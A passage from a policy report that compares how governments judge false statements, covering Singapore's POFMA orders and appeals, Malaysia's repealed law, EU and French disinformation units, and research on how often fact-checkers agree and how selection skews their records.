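2. The POFMA Office issues the order, which has to identify the false statement and give the minister's grounds for calling it false.
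3. The recipient publishes a notice stating that the statement is false, or linking to the government's version, or both. Ignoring the order is a crime, for which an individual can go to prison for up to a year.
4. A recipient who disagrees asks the minister to cancel the order. If the minister refuses, the recipient can appeal to the High Court, but must display the notice in the meantime.
5. The High Court looks at the facts afresh. A further appeal to the Court of Appeal needs permission, according to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law.

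According to UKSLSS, a society of Singaporean law students in Britain, the court can cancel an order on appeal only if the recipient didn't communicate the statement in Singapore, the statement is true or isn't a statement of fact, or it is technically impossible to comply. The recipient can't win this appeal by showing that the error was trivial and that a correction served no public interest, because the Act leaves that judgement to the minister.

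### Who has to prove what

The Act doesn't specify whether the minister must prove a statement false or the speaker must prove it true. In 2020, the first two High Court judges to consider this disagreed, with one putting the burden on the government and the other on the speaker. The Court of Appeal settled the question in October 2021, in a judgment that Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* explains in detail.

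The recipient must first show "a prima facie case of reasonable suspicion" that the order is defective, which means giving enough evidence to raise a real doubt. The minister must then answer that case, and the court decides which side is more likely to be right.

The court was worried about people making baseless allegations and forcing ministers to disprove them. One of the two appeals was a fair example. The news website The Online Citizen had repeated a Malaysian group's claim that Singapore prison officers were told to kick a prisoner's neck if the rope broke during a hanging. The website offered no evidence and lost its appeal. But an outsider can't inspect an execution chamber, and where the government holds all the records, even a modest requirement for evidence can defeat an appeal by someone whose suspicion is correct.

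The Online Citizen had presented the claim as a neutral report of what the group said, but the court held that this made no difference. East StratCom had condemned the Dutch newspaper De Gelderlander on similar grounds and had to retract. In Singapore, the law now says that neutrally reporting someone else's claim is no defence.

Two other parts of the ruling favour ministers. The judges accepted that a post may have several reasonable meanings, but held that an order is valid if just one of them is false. They also held that the speaker need not have known the statement was false or meant to deceive anyone. Singapore's Court of Appeal reasoned in *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v AG* (2021) that the Act exists to protect readers, some of whom will take the false meaning and believe it. That is a sensible reason for publishing a clarification, but a poor one for making a speaker announce that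 a statement is false when many readers correctly understood it as true. The judges seem to have recognised some of this difficulty, because they suggested, without deciding, that a speaker might escape an order by publicly disowning the unintended meaning.

In the other appeal, the Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party, had written about "a rising proportion" of Singaporean professionals and managers losing their jobs. The minister read this as a claim that the number was rising, which was false. The court agreed that an appreciable part of the audience would read it that way, so the order was valid whether or not the proportion was rising.

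The party did win on a second point. It had published a graph showing falling employment among "local" professionals, and the minister had called this false using figures that included permanent residents. The court found that readers would take "local" to mean citizens, since the post mentioned "home-grown" talent. The minister had refuted a claim the party hadn't made, so the court cancelled that half of the order.

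In the same ruling, Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon rejected the Attorney-General's argument that the constitution doesn't protect a falsehood even before a court has ruled on it. He called it "untenable" to treat a statement as false merely because a minister says so, according to Mothership (2021), a Singapore news site. Until a court decides, the statement keeps its constitutional protection. But the court held that a correction order doesn't restrict free speech, because the speaker can leave the post up and add that the order is under challenge.

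### The orders so far

By 1 July 2026 the government had used the Act in 92 cases, according to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). One case can produce several orders.

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Correction orders to the speaker | 146 |
| Orders to a platform to show a correction to users who saw the post | 39 |
| Orders to carry a correction to all users or readers | 5 |
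| Orders to a speaker to stop communicating a statement | 0 |
| Orders to a platform to disable access to a statement | 0 |
| Orders to internet providers to block a site | 5 |
| Orders to disable access to a "declared online location" | 3 |

The zeros support the government's argument that the Act mostly adds information. But ministers have also blocked some publishers' entire sites, which removes true articles along with false ones.

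The first orders, in late 2019, went to opposition politicians, an opposition party and a website critical of the government. From 2020 to early 2023, a little over half of the cases concerned Covid. In 2024 an opposition MP, Hazel Poa, asked the government why it approached mainstream media outlets informally about errors but didn't give other publishers the same chance before issuing an order. She called the informal approach "established practice", according to the parliamentary record published by the digital ministry (MDDI, 2024). If she is right, the public count of orders understates how often mainstream outlets make mistakes and makes independent ones look worse by comparison.

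The government and the courts have reversed very few orders. The government cancelled one correction order, one order to a platform and one blocking order in September 2023, and lifted another blocking order in June 2026. Courts appear to have overturned only half of one order, in the Singapore Democratic Party's case, and the High Court rejected a later challenge by the same party in 2022. The courts may have found so few errors because ministers choose their cases carefully, or because most recipients would rather post a notice than pay for a lawsuit they would lose if even one reading of their statement were false.

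In 2026 the government became tougher on The Online Citizen. In March it ordered the website to publish a correction in The Straits Times, the country's main newspaper, as well as online. *TOC's repeat falsehoods and offline spread risk cited* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that the minister cited the website's record of falsehoods and the risk that they would spread beyond its online readers. The website received another order that month over an article about law enforcement. It complied but protested in *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (The Online Citizen, 2026) that it had drawn inferences from parliamentary answers and patterns of enforcement. The distinction between fact and inference matters because the Act covers only statements of fact, but it can be hard to draw. Someone who writes that a ministry pursues its critics harder than its friends may be reporting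 a count, offering an interpretation, or both.

In June the digital ministry announced that it would designate two more websites as declared online locations, including an alternative site of The Online Citizen, according to CNA's *2 websites set up by The Online Citizen to bypass POFMA restrictions* (2026). A site with that label must tell visitors about it and can't carry paid content. In October the first trial for defying a correction order began. The activist Kokila Annamalai, who had answered her order with an article headed "I Defy", is contesting the charge, according to CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026).

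### Malaysia's law and the change of government

Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act took effect in April 2018, weeks before a general election. Under the act, anyone who maliciously spread news that was "wholly or partly false" committed a crime punishable by up to six years in prison. The government couldn't convict anyone by its own verdict, because courts decided guilt, but police and prosecutors chose whom to pursue.

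The first person convicted was a Danish visitor who had posted a video accusing the police of taking 50 minutes to respond to a shooting. The police said they had taken eight. He pleaded guilty and received a week in jail and a fine. His claim may well have been wrong, but the police were again a party to the dispute.

In early May the police began investigating the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad, over his claim that his plane had been sabotaged. His coalition won the election on 9 May and gained control of the law. The new government could have used it against the politicians who wrote it, but tried to repeal it instead. The lower house voted for repeal in August 2018, but the Senate, where the old ruling coalition still had a majority, rejected the bill. Parliament did not complete the repeal until December 2019.

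Mahathir's government, which had repealed the law, fell in early 2020. In March 2021 its successor used emergency powers to make false news about Covid or the state of emergency a crime.

### Who can reverse the verdict, and how fast?

| | India's 2023 rule | Singapore's 2019 Act | Malaysia's 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the statement | A unit of the government's press office | A minister | A criminal court |
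| Who outside government can reverse the verdict | A court, if a platform keeps the post up and someone sues or prosecutes it | The High Court, on an appeal by the recipient | A higher court |
| Time taken | No case, because the rule never operated; striking it down took almost 18 months | 28 and 53 days for the first two High Court rulings; nearly 22 months for the one partial reversal | Repealing the Act took 20 months |

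Singapore's system offers better recourse than the one India proposed, because the recipient of an order can appeal directly, without relying on a platform to challenge it, and a judge re-examines the facts. The Singapore High Court also ruled quickly by the standards of litigation. The Online Citizen received its order on 22 January 2020, and the court decided *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2020) on 19 February. The Singapore Democratic Party received its orders on 14 December 2019, and the court decided *Singapore Democratic Party v Attorney-General* (2020) on 5 February.

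India's challengers did better in another way, because no verdict took effect while judges were deciding whether the system was lawful. The government first held off naming a unit, and then the Supreme Court stepped in. In Singapore, the verdict applies before the review. A temporary notice does less damage than a temporary removal, but it can still do harm if people have to make up their minds before the review ends.

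From December 2019, the Singapore Democratic Party had to tell voters that its graph was false. The Court of Appeal cancelled that part of the order fifteen months after the July 2020 general election. The High Court had ruled in 28 days, but even that would have been too slow to correct a mistaken order made during the nine-day campaign.

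## Which safeguards have governments built in, and did they work?

Because a court can reverse a bad verdict only after it has been issued, several governments have tried to prevent bad verdicts. Some have limited what a unit may judge and added outside supervision, while others have left verdicts to independent fact-checkers. These safeguards are hard to evaluate because units don't publish the verdicts they decided not to issue.

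### Judging behaviour instead of truth

To identify foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), the EU looks at how a message spreads. In its threat report, the EEAS (2026) counts incidents, which are actions that one or more "threat actors" carry out with intent to deceive. Analysts break each incident into content, such as posts and videos, and techniques, such as impersonating a newspaper or running a network of fake accounts.

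The approach works well on Falsos Amigos, the nickname for a Chinese network of about twelve seemingly independent news websites. Investigators linked the sites through a web domain registered by a Chinese state-owned company. The sites often published reworded articles from the state broadcaster CGTN at almost the same time as CGTN itself, and some pages still displayed error messages and prompts from AI tools. None of this evidence depends on whether the articles were true. Even an accurate article would belong to the operation, because the site hid where it came from.

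A behaviour test would also have cleared the three Dutch articles that EUvsDisinfo wrongly listed. De Gelderlander, for instance, was a real newspaper reporting a real press conference under its own name. In a 2025 conference talk summarised in *Shifting the Perception*, Siim Kumpas argued more generally that the focus should shift from a narrow concern with problematic content to manipulative behaviour.

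The EEAS detected 540 incidents in 2025, involving about 10,500 websites and social media channels. It attributed 29% of them to Russia and 6% to China. It could not attribute the other 65%, although it saw signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

These figures come from a selective sample that the EEAS says is not representative. For example, 88% of the content it recorded was on X, partly because X's data is easier to get. Incidents involving AI rose from 41 in 2024 to 147 in 2025. AI use has clearly grown, but analysts may also have become better at spotting it.

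The unattributed incidents are a problem because the concept covers only foreign activity. The EEAS mapped about 3,000 of the most active channels and classed 14% as official, state-controlled or state-linked, and the other 86% as "state-aligned". A channel might align with Moscow because Moscow secretly runs it, because its owner makes money from Russian material, or because its owner agrees with Russia. Analysts can't distinguish these cases by the opinions a channel shares with Moscow, but shared servers and synchronised posting can help.

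Analysts also end up judging content when they describe an incident's aim. The EEAS sorts the aims of Russian and Chinese incidents into five types: dismiss, distort, distract, dismay and divide. An analyst who records that a post distorts an event must have a view of what happened. "Dismiss", the most common aim in the Chinese incidents, includes arguing that criticisms of China are biased. People openly make such arguments every day, so one can count as manipulation only if it is spread deceptively.

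In *The EU's FIMI Turn*, Proto, Lamoso-González and Bouza García (2025) call the concept of FIMI circular. If the EU assumes that Russia always intends to manipulate, they argue, anything from a Russian source becomes FIMI, even if it is true. This is a fair criticism of careless use of the label, but it doesn't apply to Falsos Amigos, where the evidence of deception doesn't depend on the opinions in the articles.

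They also object that the EEAS applies the concept only to Russia and China, and ask whether it would cover Elon Musk's support for the far-right AfD party in Germany's 2025 election. Musk endorsed the party under his own name, so the endorsement would not meet the definition. Secretly adjusting X to promote the party might meet it, but a unit that looks only for Russian and Chinese operations wouldn't find out whether that had happened.

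A unit that judges behaviour can still raise false alarms, typically by misidentifying who is responsible. TEPSA's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience* (2026) recounts that in December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the release of intelligence about Russian campaigns, particularly on TikTok. The Romanian investigative site Snoop then reported, citing the tax authority, that the National Liberal Party had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up helping the first-round winner, Călin Georgescu. The party denied that it had meant to promote him. Russia may well have interfered too, but this campaign, which had looked foreign, seems to have had a domestic sponsor.

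One protection against this error is to judge whether a set of accounts belongs together separately from whether a particular government runs it. The EEAS says that it and France's agency Viginum have agreed to use a common method that does this. They first group incidents, tools and techniques that seem to come from the same operator, who may be unknown. Naming a government is a later step that needs more evidence.

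The EEAS has added the behaviour test but still uses the old one. Its EUvsDisinfo database had documented more than 19,500 cases by the end of 2025, about twice as many as when the auditors examined it in 2020. The behaviour test is better, but it does not protect editors whose articles are added to that database.

### Limiting the unit to foreign actors

France created Viginum in July 2021 under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat. An official told MPs that four criteria in the founding decree define its remit, according to an Assemblée nationale record. An operation has to meet all four:

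- A foreign state or other foreign body is involved, directly or indirectly.
- The spread is deliberate, on a massive scale, and artificial or automated.
- The claims are manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
- The operation could harm the nation's fundamental interests.

The third criterion requires Viginum to make some judgement about truth, although its deputy head has said that the agency doesn't determine whether individual claims are true. In an interview with Opexnews, the agency described its task as exposing "manifestly inaccurate or misleading" narratives that foreign actors amplify by inauthentic means. So Viginum does judge content, but only in obvious cases and alongside other evidence.

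Requiring a story to meet several criteria at once can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose analysts wrongly call 5% of true stories misleading and wrongly see a foreign network behind 2% of them. If the two errors are independent, analysts will make both errors on only 0.1% of true stories. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because an analyst who thinks a story sounds like Russian propaganda may be quicker to see a Russian network behind it. Requiring several criteria also causes more misses, since a harmful lie that doesn't meet all of them is outside the remit.

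The foreign criterion seems to exclude some cases. Viginum has documented 259 instances of manipulation since 2021 and linked 174 of them to foreign interference, according to *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen* (2026) by HCSP, a French government planning body. That leaves 85, about a third, without an established foreign link. But Viginum had to examine those 85 to find this out, so limiting whom it may accuse doesn't stop it from looking at French people's posts. A second decree, of December 2021, regulates its automated processing of personal data. The government consulted the national data protection authority before issuing it, according to Confrontations Europe (2024).

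Foreign operations often use material that French people then discuss sincerely. In autumn 2023, somebody stencilled blue Stars of David on buildings in and around Paris. France's foreign ministry announced that Viginum had found 1,095 bots on X, linked to a Russian network, that had published 2,589 posts about the graffiti. The photographs were real, and many French people who shared them were genuinely alarmed about antisemitism. Viginum reported on the bots and didn't accuse those people of spreading disinformation. It is hard to say which claim was "manifestly inaccurate", but the operation was presumably misleading because it made the graffiti look like the spontaneous work of French antisemites.

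In the March 2026 municipal elections, Viginum identified four foreign operations. Known pro-Russian groups ran two of them and newly identified ones ran the other two, its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told IRIS (2026), a French think tank. Four is few for elections in about 35,000 municipalities, which suggests restraint, but the count doesn't show how many operations Viginum missed.

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in January 2022, also deals only with foreign attempts to influence Sweden, not domestic debate. Within weeks, videos and posts, many in Arabic, were claiming that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. The agency traced much of the campaign to a foreign Arabic-language outlet. But the case was difficult because Swedish authorities do sometimes take children into care, and some of the protesters were parents who had lost custody of theirs.

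The agency could expose the outlet and explain what the law allows, but it had no authority to decide whether social workers had treated a particular family fairly. This division of work is sensible, but a parent with a justified complaint may find it harder to be heard once the public has learned that the story is a foreign campaign.

A rule limited to foreign activity protects citizens only if officials interpret "foreign" narrowly. Under Viktor Orbán, Hungary set up a Sovereignty Protection Office, which investigated the news site Átlátszó and the local branch of Transparency International because they received money from abroad. Both were Hungarian organisations that had exposed corruption. Viginum's decree is harder to abuse in this way because, besides foreign involvement, it requires artificial spread and a manifestly inaccurate or misleading claim.

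### Outside supervision

An ethics and scientific committee monitors Viginum. Its members have backgrounds in the courts, science or the media. According to Vie publique, a French government information site, the committee receives every analysis Viginum produces and publishes an annual report.

The French committee has an advantage over the outsiders who judged EUvsDisinfo and the British unit because it can see everything. It can read the weak cases as well as the ones Viginum is proud of, and can ask why an analyst blamed a foreign actor.

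The committee can make recommendations, but it can't block a publication or order a correction. It also belongs to the same secretariat as Viginum, so the secretariat's head is responsible for both sides of any disagreement. There is no well-known case in which the committee led Viginum to withdraw a finding. Viginum may not have made a serious public mistake, or the committee may have settled problems privately or missed them. An annual count of the analyses the committee questioned, and of those Viginum changed as a result, would help readers tell which explanation is right.

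Viginum also publishes technical evidence that outsiders can check. In February 2024 it exposed a Russian network it called Portal Kombat and listed 193 websites. Other researchers, including the Finnish company CheckFirst, have since tracked the network's growth, and the EEAS reports that the network is now suspected of flooding the internet with false claims to influence AI models. This independent tracking is better evidence that Viginum was right than a committee's approval would be. It was possible because websites leave technical traces that anyone can inspect. Outsiders can't check a verdict based on secret intelligence this way, so the committee's review matters more in those cases.

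### Keeping the state from ranking the press

In late April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown, the French government opened a web page called "Désinfox coronavirus". It collected fact-checks of coronavirus rumours from five news organisations (Agence France-Presse, Le Monde, Libération, 20 Minutes and franceinfo), and the government wrote no verdicts of its own.

Journalists objected anyway. Associations representing about thirty newsrooms, including some whose work the page recommended, published a statement saying that the state is not the arbiter of information. A journalists' union took the matter to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. On 5 May the culture minister, Franck Riester, told parliament that the government had withdrawn the page, so the court never ruled on it.

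Even if all the fact-checks were correct, the government's choice of them implied that these outlets were reliable and left readers wondering about other outlets. A government is also unlikely to pick fact-checks that catch its own mistakes. In March the government's spokeswoman had been telling healthy people that they didn't need masks, advice the government later reversed.

The government could have helped frightened people find good information quickly without the page, by publishing health advice under its own name or linking to a directory of fact-checkers compiled by someone else.

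This error was corrected less than a week after the government's spokeswoman promoted the page, whereas the Dutch publishers waited more than two years for their retraction. The correction happened because a free press was organised enough to protest and the government could drop the page without losing much, not because of any official safeguard.

### Leaving verdicts to independent fact-checkers

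If officials shouldn't judge articles, they can leave the job to fact-checkers outside government. The main international standard is the code of principles of the International Fact-Checking Network, which is based at the Poynter Institute in the United States. The network introduced the code in 2016, and organisations that sign it make five commitments:

- **Fairness:** they apply the same standard to every side and don't take positions on the policies they check.
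- **Sources:** they give readers enough detail to repeat the check.
- **Funding:** they disclose who owns and pays for them.
- **Methods:** they explain how they choose and check claims and, where possible, ask the person who made a claim for evidence.
- **Corrections:** they publish a corrections policy and correct errors openly.

An outside assessor examines each applicant's published work before the network's board decides whether to admit the applicant. Organisations can't sign the code if a state or party controls their editorial work, which would exclude India's Press Information Bureau. The code also covers much of what Alemanno and his colleagues wanted EUvsDisinfo to do, namely publish its method and contact the people it judges.

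The network has acted on at least one prominent complaint. In 2019 the fact-checker Science Feedback rated as false a claim by Lila Rose, an anti-abortion activist, that abortion is never medically necessary. Four Republican senators complained that two doctors who helped with the check had ties to abortion-rights groups. The network found that Science Feedback should have told readers about those ties, but did not find the verdict wrong. So the code let critics expose a conflict of interest, but the network wasn't re-judging whether Rose's claim was true.

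A common objection to this arrangement is that a fact-checker that depends on a government grant may hesitate to investigate that government, even if every verdict it publishes is accurate. The European Commission supports a separate European network for fact-checking standards, according to Mazzantini (2026). The Commission's plans for protecting democracy also include a new European Network of Fact-Checkers.

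The international code allows fact-checkers to take public money but requires those that do to explain how they keep funders from influencing their findings. This disclosure helps readers judge a verdict about the funder, but it doesn't help them notice which of the funder's claims were never checked. A researcher could look for such omissions by comparing how often publicly funded and other fact-checkers examine the same government's claims, allowing for differences in what they usually cover.

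Refusing public money would not solve the problem, because private funders have interests too. Many fact-checkers have depended on payments from Meta, whose platforms carry the posts they check. A fixed grant lasting several years, awarded by a panel that ministers don't appoint, would give a government less influence than one it can cancel every year. But somebody still has to choose who gets the grants, which raises the same problem as the French web page.

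### What the European Centre for Democratic Resilience has adopted

The European Centre for Democratic Resilience, the EU's newest body in this field, began work on 24 February 2026. The European Commission describes it as a "voluntary strategic hub" for governments in *The new European Centre for Democratic Resilience starts its work* (2026). The Commission runs its secretariat, and all 27 member states take part. Its job is to help them share information, train staff, and develop common methods and early warnings, but it has no power to order a correction or removal.

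It has adopted the safeguards unevenly:

| Safeguard | The Centre's position |
|---|---|
| Judging behaviour | Partly adopted: it deals with FIMI, but also with disinformation, which the EU defines partly by whether content is false |
| Foreign actors only | Not adopted: disinformation can come from inside the EU |
| Outside supervision | A forum for outside groups, but no equivalent of Viginum's committee |
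| Not ranking the press | Publishers have asked for clear safeguards |
| Independent fact-checkers | They can join the forum, and the Commission promises to respect their independence |

The European Commission's *European Democracy Shield* (2025), which includes the plan for the Centre, mentions Viginum and the Swedish agency as existing national structures but doesn't extend either agency's legal limits to the Centre. The omission matters less while the Centre only coordinates. But governments will apply the concepts and warnings it develops, so an overly broad definition of manipulation could lead to similar mistakes in many countries.

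Critics disagree about whether the Centre is too strong or too weak. The European Conservative's *EU Creates New Body To Police 'Disinformation' Across the Bloc* argues that the Centre's election work, its contacts with platforms and the Commission's secretariat amount to more than voluntary cooperation. TEPSA, a network of European policy institutes, complains that the wider plan relies on soft law and that the Centre's likely effect is unclear. TEPSA is more accurate about the Centre's formal powers. The European Conservative has a point about influence, because the US Disinformation Governance Board also had no power over the public but could have shaped what other agencies did.

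TEPSA also warns that illiberal governments could co-opt the Centre. A government that treats critical journalists as foreign agents could push for the same approach when members discuss common methods. Free Press Unlimited's *Independent media are a core player for Europe's democratic resilience* therefore asks for strong safeguards against influence by governments or political interests. Such safeguards will be difficult to achieve in a body whose main members are governments.

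News Media Europe's *Statement on the establishment of the European Centre for Democratic Resilience* (2026) supports cooperation between governments but says the Centre should not assess the accuracy of professional journalism. Publishers have an obvious interest in avoiding scrutiny, and newspapers do print falsehoods. But the Centre would lose little by agreeing, because it can share evidence of fake accounts and cloned websites without rating newspapers.

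The Stakeholder Platform, a planned forum for outsiders, is for exchanging expertise. In July 2026 EPD's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience Stakeholder Platform* (2026), a blueprint from civil society groups, proposed adding an independent advisory body. The Platform has held two pilot meetings and is accepting applications until 17 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *European Centre for Democratic Resilience*. It should be fully operating in spring 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new push against disinformation through democratic resilience platform* (2026). The Centre had already scheduled a workshop on common concepts, methods and standards for 23 November 2026, months before most of the outside groups could take part.

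## How reliable are fact-checkers' verdicts, and who believes them?

A government that leaves verdicts to independent fact-checkers no longer has to judge its own critics, but it depends on the fact-checkers being right and on the public believing them. Fact-checkers rarely contradict each other about plain falsehoods, but they disagree much more often about partly true statements and about material that somebody else chose for them. Their corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate, even among people who distrust fact-checkers, though the effect on those people is smaller.

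### The dispute over method

Uscinski and Butler argued in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013) that fact-checkers use unsound methods. They objected that fact-checkers give a single rating to a statement containing several facts and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events happen. They attributed both practices to the assumption that facts are never open to interpretation.

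The Spanish fact-checker Newtral checked a claim that Marine Le Pen's party and the Spanish left-wing party Podemos had voted in the European Parliament against the liberals' proposal to recognise Juan Guaidó as president of Venezuela. Fernández-Roldán and Teira (2024), in *The epistemic status of reproducibility in political fact-checking*, point out that this is two claims, one about who made the proposal and one about who opposed it. Three parties besides the liberals had co-sponsored the proposal, and parties besides Le Pen's and Podemos had voted against it. Newtral rated the whole statement "misleading" without explaining how it had combined the two claims into one rating.

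Fact-checkers also have to decide what to measure. When the president of Andalusia said her region had the same number of graduates as countries like Germany, Newtral rated this true because it compared percentages. When she said Andalusia had created the most jobs of any Spanish region, Newtral rated this true using absolute numbers. The claim about graduates would have been absurd in absolute numbers, since Germany has about ten times as many people as Andalusia.

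Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from anecdotes without counting anything. Her study compared fact-checks of American political advertisements and found that different fact-checkers were highly consistent. Uscinski (2015) answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* that agreement proves little, because fact-checkers who share a political bias would also agree.

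Uscinski is right that two fact-checkers can agree and both be wrong, so comparing their verdicts can't prove that they are reliable. But disagreements can show that they are unreliable. If two fact-checkers give opposite verdicts on 10% of the claims they share, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate on those claims is at least 5%.

### How often they agree

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. PolitiFact had published 1,178 checks and the Post 325, but only 77 statements were checked by both. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Fact checking*, the two outlets gave the same rating to 49 of these (64%) and close ratings to another 22, which raises agreement to 92% if close ratings are counted. Lim found that they agreed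 fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the "half true" or "mostly false" range.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, worked with a much larger sample. They used software to match claims between about 11,600 articles from Snopes, a site that investigates rumours, and about 10,700 from PolitiFact. Of the 749 Snopes claims with a match, 521 (69.6%) had the same rating in both places. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

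| Reason for different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "satire" and "miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The two outlets focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes rated the claim "unproven" and PolitiFact rated it "false" | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction was over the politician Ben Carson, who had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Both sites checked a claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes thought he meant immigrants and rated the claim mostly true. PolitiFact thought "anyone" could include any American and rated it mostly false.

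The figure of one contradiction in 749 overstates how consistent the fact-checkers are. The 57 pairs that were not really the same claim shouldn't count as agreement or disagreement, and without them 75% of pairs have identical ratings. Some of the other differences could also matter in practice. Snopes rated "false" a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise, while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because the budget for their offices had gone up. A reader would learn much the same from either article, but a platform that removes false posts and only labels mostly false ones would remove a post making this claim if it used Snopes and label it if it used PolitiFact.

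In an appendix, Lee and colleagues report testing their matching software on statements that Lim's study had matched by hand. About a quarter of the software's matches were wrong, and it missed about three in ten of the real ones.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact's and the Washington Post's verdicts on statements from Donald Trump's first presidency. Of 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, 77% were also in the Post's database of his false and misleading claims. For the 109 statements that both outlets had graded, the grades matched moderately, at 0.45 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The outlets agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", its worst grade, but the Post's grades for PolitiFact's half-truths looked random. When Trump said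 he had won awards for environmental protection, the Post gave the claim its harshest grade, while PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land.

Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers almost always agree on whether a statement is true or false, and differ mainly on how false it is. Their evidence is good but incomplete. The Post's database contained only false and misleading statements, so any of the 513 that the Post had checked and found true would have been missing from it. The reverse comparison is more convincing. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, only one was in the Post's database, although the Post had tried to cover everything Trump said in public.

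The four researchers also checked ten of the statements themselves, without looking at published fact-checks. They all agreed on eight. On the other two, three said "false" and the fourth thought the evidence too ambiguous to decide. This partly answers Uscinski, though ten statements is a small sample and the four academics may share biases too.

The least favorable results come from Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. Facebook supplied 207 articles that its systems had selected for reasons such as being widely shared or likely to mislead. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article and rated it true, misleading, false or impossible to judge. All three chose the same category for only 49% of the articles, and for 9% they chose three different ones. Their kappa was 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and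 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less about political articles than about others.

| Study | Material | Items compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | Statements by presidential candidates | 77 | 64% identical, 92% identical or close |
| Lee and colleagues | Rumours and political claims | 749 | 70% identical |
| Markowitz and colleagues | Trump's statements as president | 109 | Correlation of 0.45 between grades |
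| Allen and colleagues | Articles flagged by Facebook | 207 | All three fact-checkers identical on 49% |

The difference is probably due largely to who chose the material. Fact-checking outlets can ignore a claim that has no clear answer, and the first three studies included only claims that two outlets had both decided to check. Allen's fact-checkers had to rate whatever Facebook sent them. A platform that receives a referral, or a government unit monitoring a rumour, is in much the same position as Allen's fact-checkers.

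There is less evidence from outside the United States, and it is less encouraging. During a live American presidential debate, several outlets checked the same 24 claims and disagreed on only three, according to Reporters' Lab's *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions*. But *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates* (Lelo, 2023) found widespread inconsistency among five Brazilian groups that covered the 2022 presidential debates, and attributed it to conflicting methods and different interpretations of the candidates' words.

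Comparisons like these may become harder as fact-checking projects close. Ryan (2026), in *Three times as many fact-checking projects stopped as started in 2025*, counted 437 active projects in June 2026, down from 464 in 2024. Glenn Kessler, who ran the Washington Post's Fact Checker, left the newspaper in 2025.

### Correct verdicts, misleading record

A fact-checker can get every verdict right and still give a false impression of who tells the truth. Suppose two senators each make 1,000 checkable statements, 100 of them false, and a fact-checker examines 50 statements by each. For Senator A, it follows up tips from suspicious readers, and 30 of the 50 turn out to be false. For Senator B, it picks statements at random, and 5 are false. The published verdicts then show that 60% of Senator A's checked statements were false, compared with 10% of Senator B's, although the two senators are equally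 truthful.

Critics in the United States often accuse fact-checkers of picking on Republicans. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, tested part of this accusation by counting PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. After allowing for factors such as media coverage and seniority, they estimated that a Republican received 0.03 more checks a year than a Democrat, with a margin of error from 0.09 fewer to 0.16 more. Fame mattered far more than party, with party leaders receiving about two extra checks a year and a fifth of the members accounting for 90% of all checks. Senator Bernie Sanders alone received more checks than all the members from 22 states combined.

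This is good evidence that PolitiFact doesn't check Republicans more often because of their party. It doesn't show whether PolitiFact chooses each party's statements in the same way or rates them by the same standard. The two senators in the example each received 50 checks, so counting checks would not have revealed a problem.

Outlets also differ in how often they publish checks confirming that a claim is true. In Lee and colleagues' data, 29% of Snopes's checks ended in "true" or "mostly true", compared with 11% of PolitiFact's. This difference doesn't show that the people PolitiFact checks are less honest, but it is a reason not to treat a politician's scorecard as a measure of honesty, or a collection of fact-checks as a fair sample of what people say. Greene and colleagues warn that an automated tool built on PolitiFact's checks may do badly on claims by less prominent politicians. They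 suggest that fact-checkers add a random sample of members of Congress and publish which statements they considered.

Selection can also mislead readers about individual stories. Allen and colleagues describe an "implied truth effect", in which people who see warnings on some stories assume somebody has verified the rest.

### When most statements are true

Careful selection does have one great advantage, which is that it keeps false alarms down. Suppose a checker is right 95% of the time, on true and false statements alike, and has to go through a million statements. How far we can trust its verdicts depends on how many of the statements are false to begin with:

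| | 2% are false | 50% are false |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| False statements caught | 19,000 | 475,000 |
| True statements wrongly flagged | 49,000 | 25,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 28% | 95% |

The checker is equally accurate in both columns, but true statements greatly outnumber false ones in the first column, as in the earlier example of the cautious and eager rules. If *b* is the share of statements that are false and *a* is the checker's accuracy, the share of flags that are correct is *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

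The second column roughly describes the situation of a fact-checker who picks out suspicious claims. Anyone who checks everything on a platform to the same standard, whether with staff, volunteers or an AI model, is probably much closer to the first.

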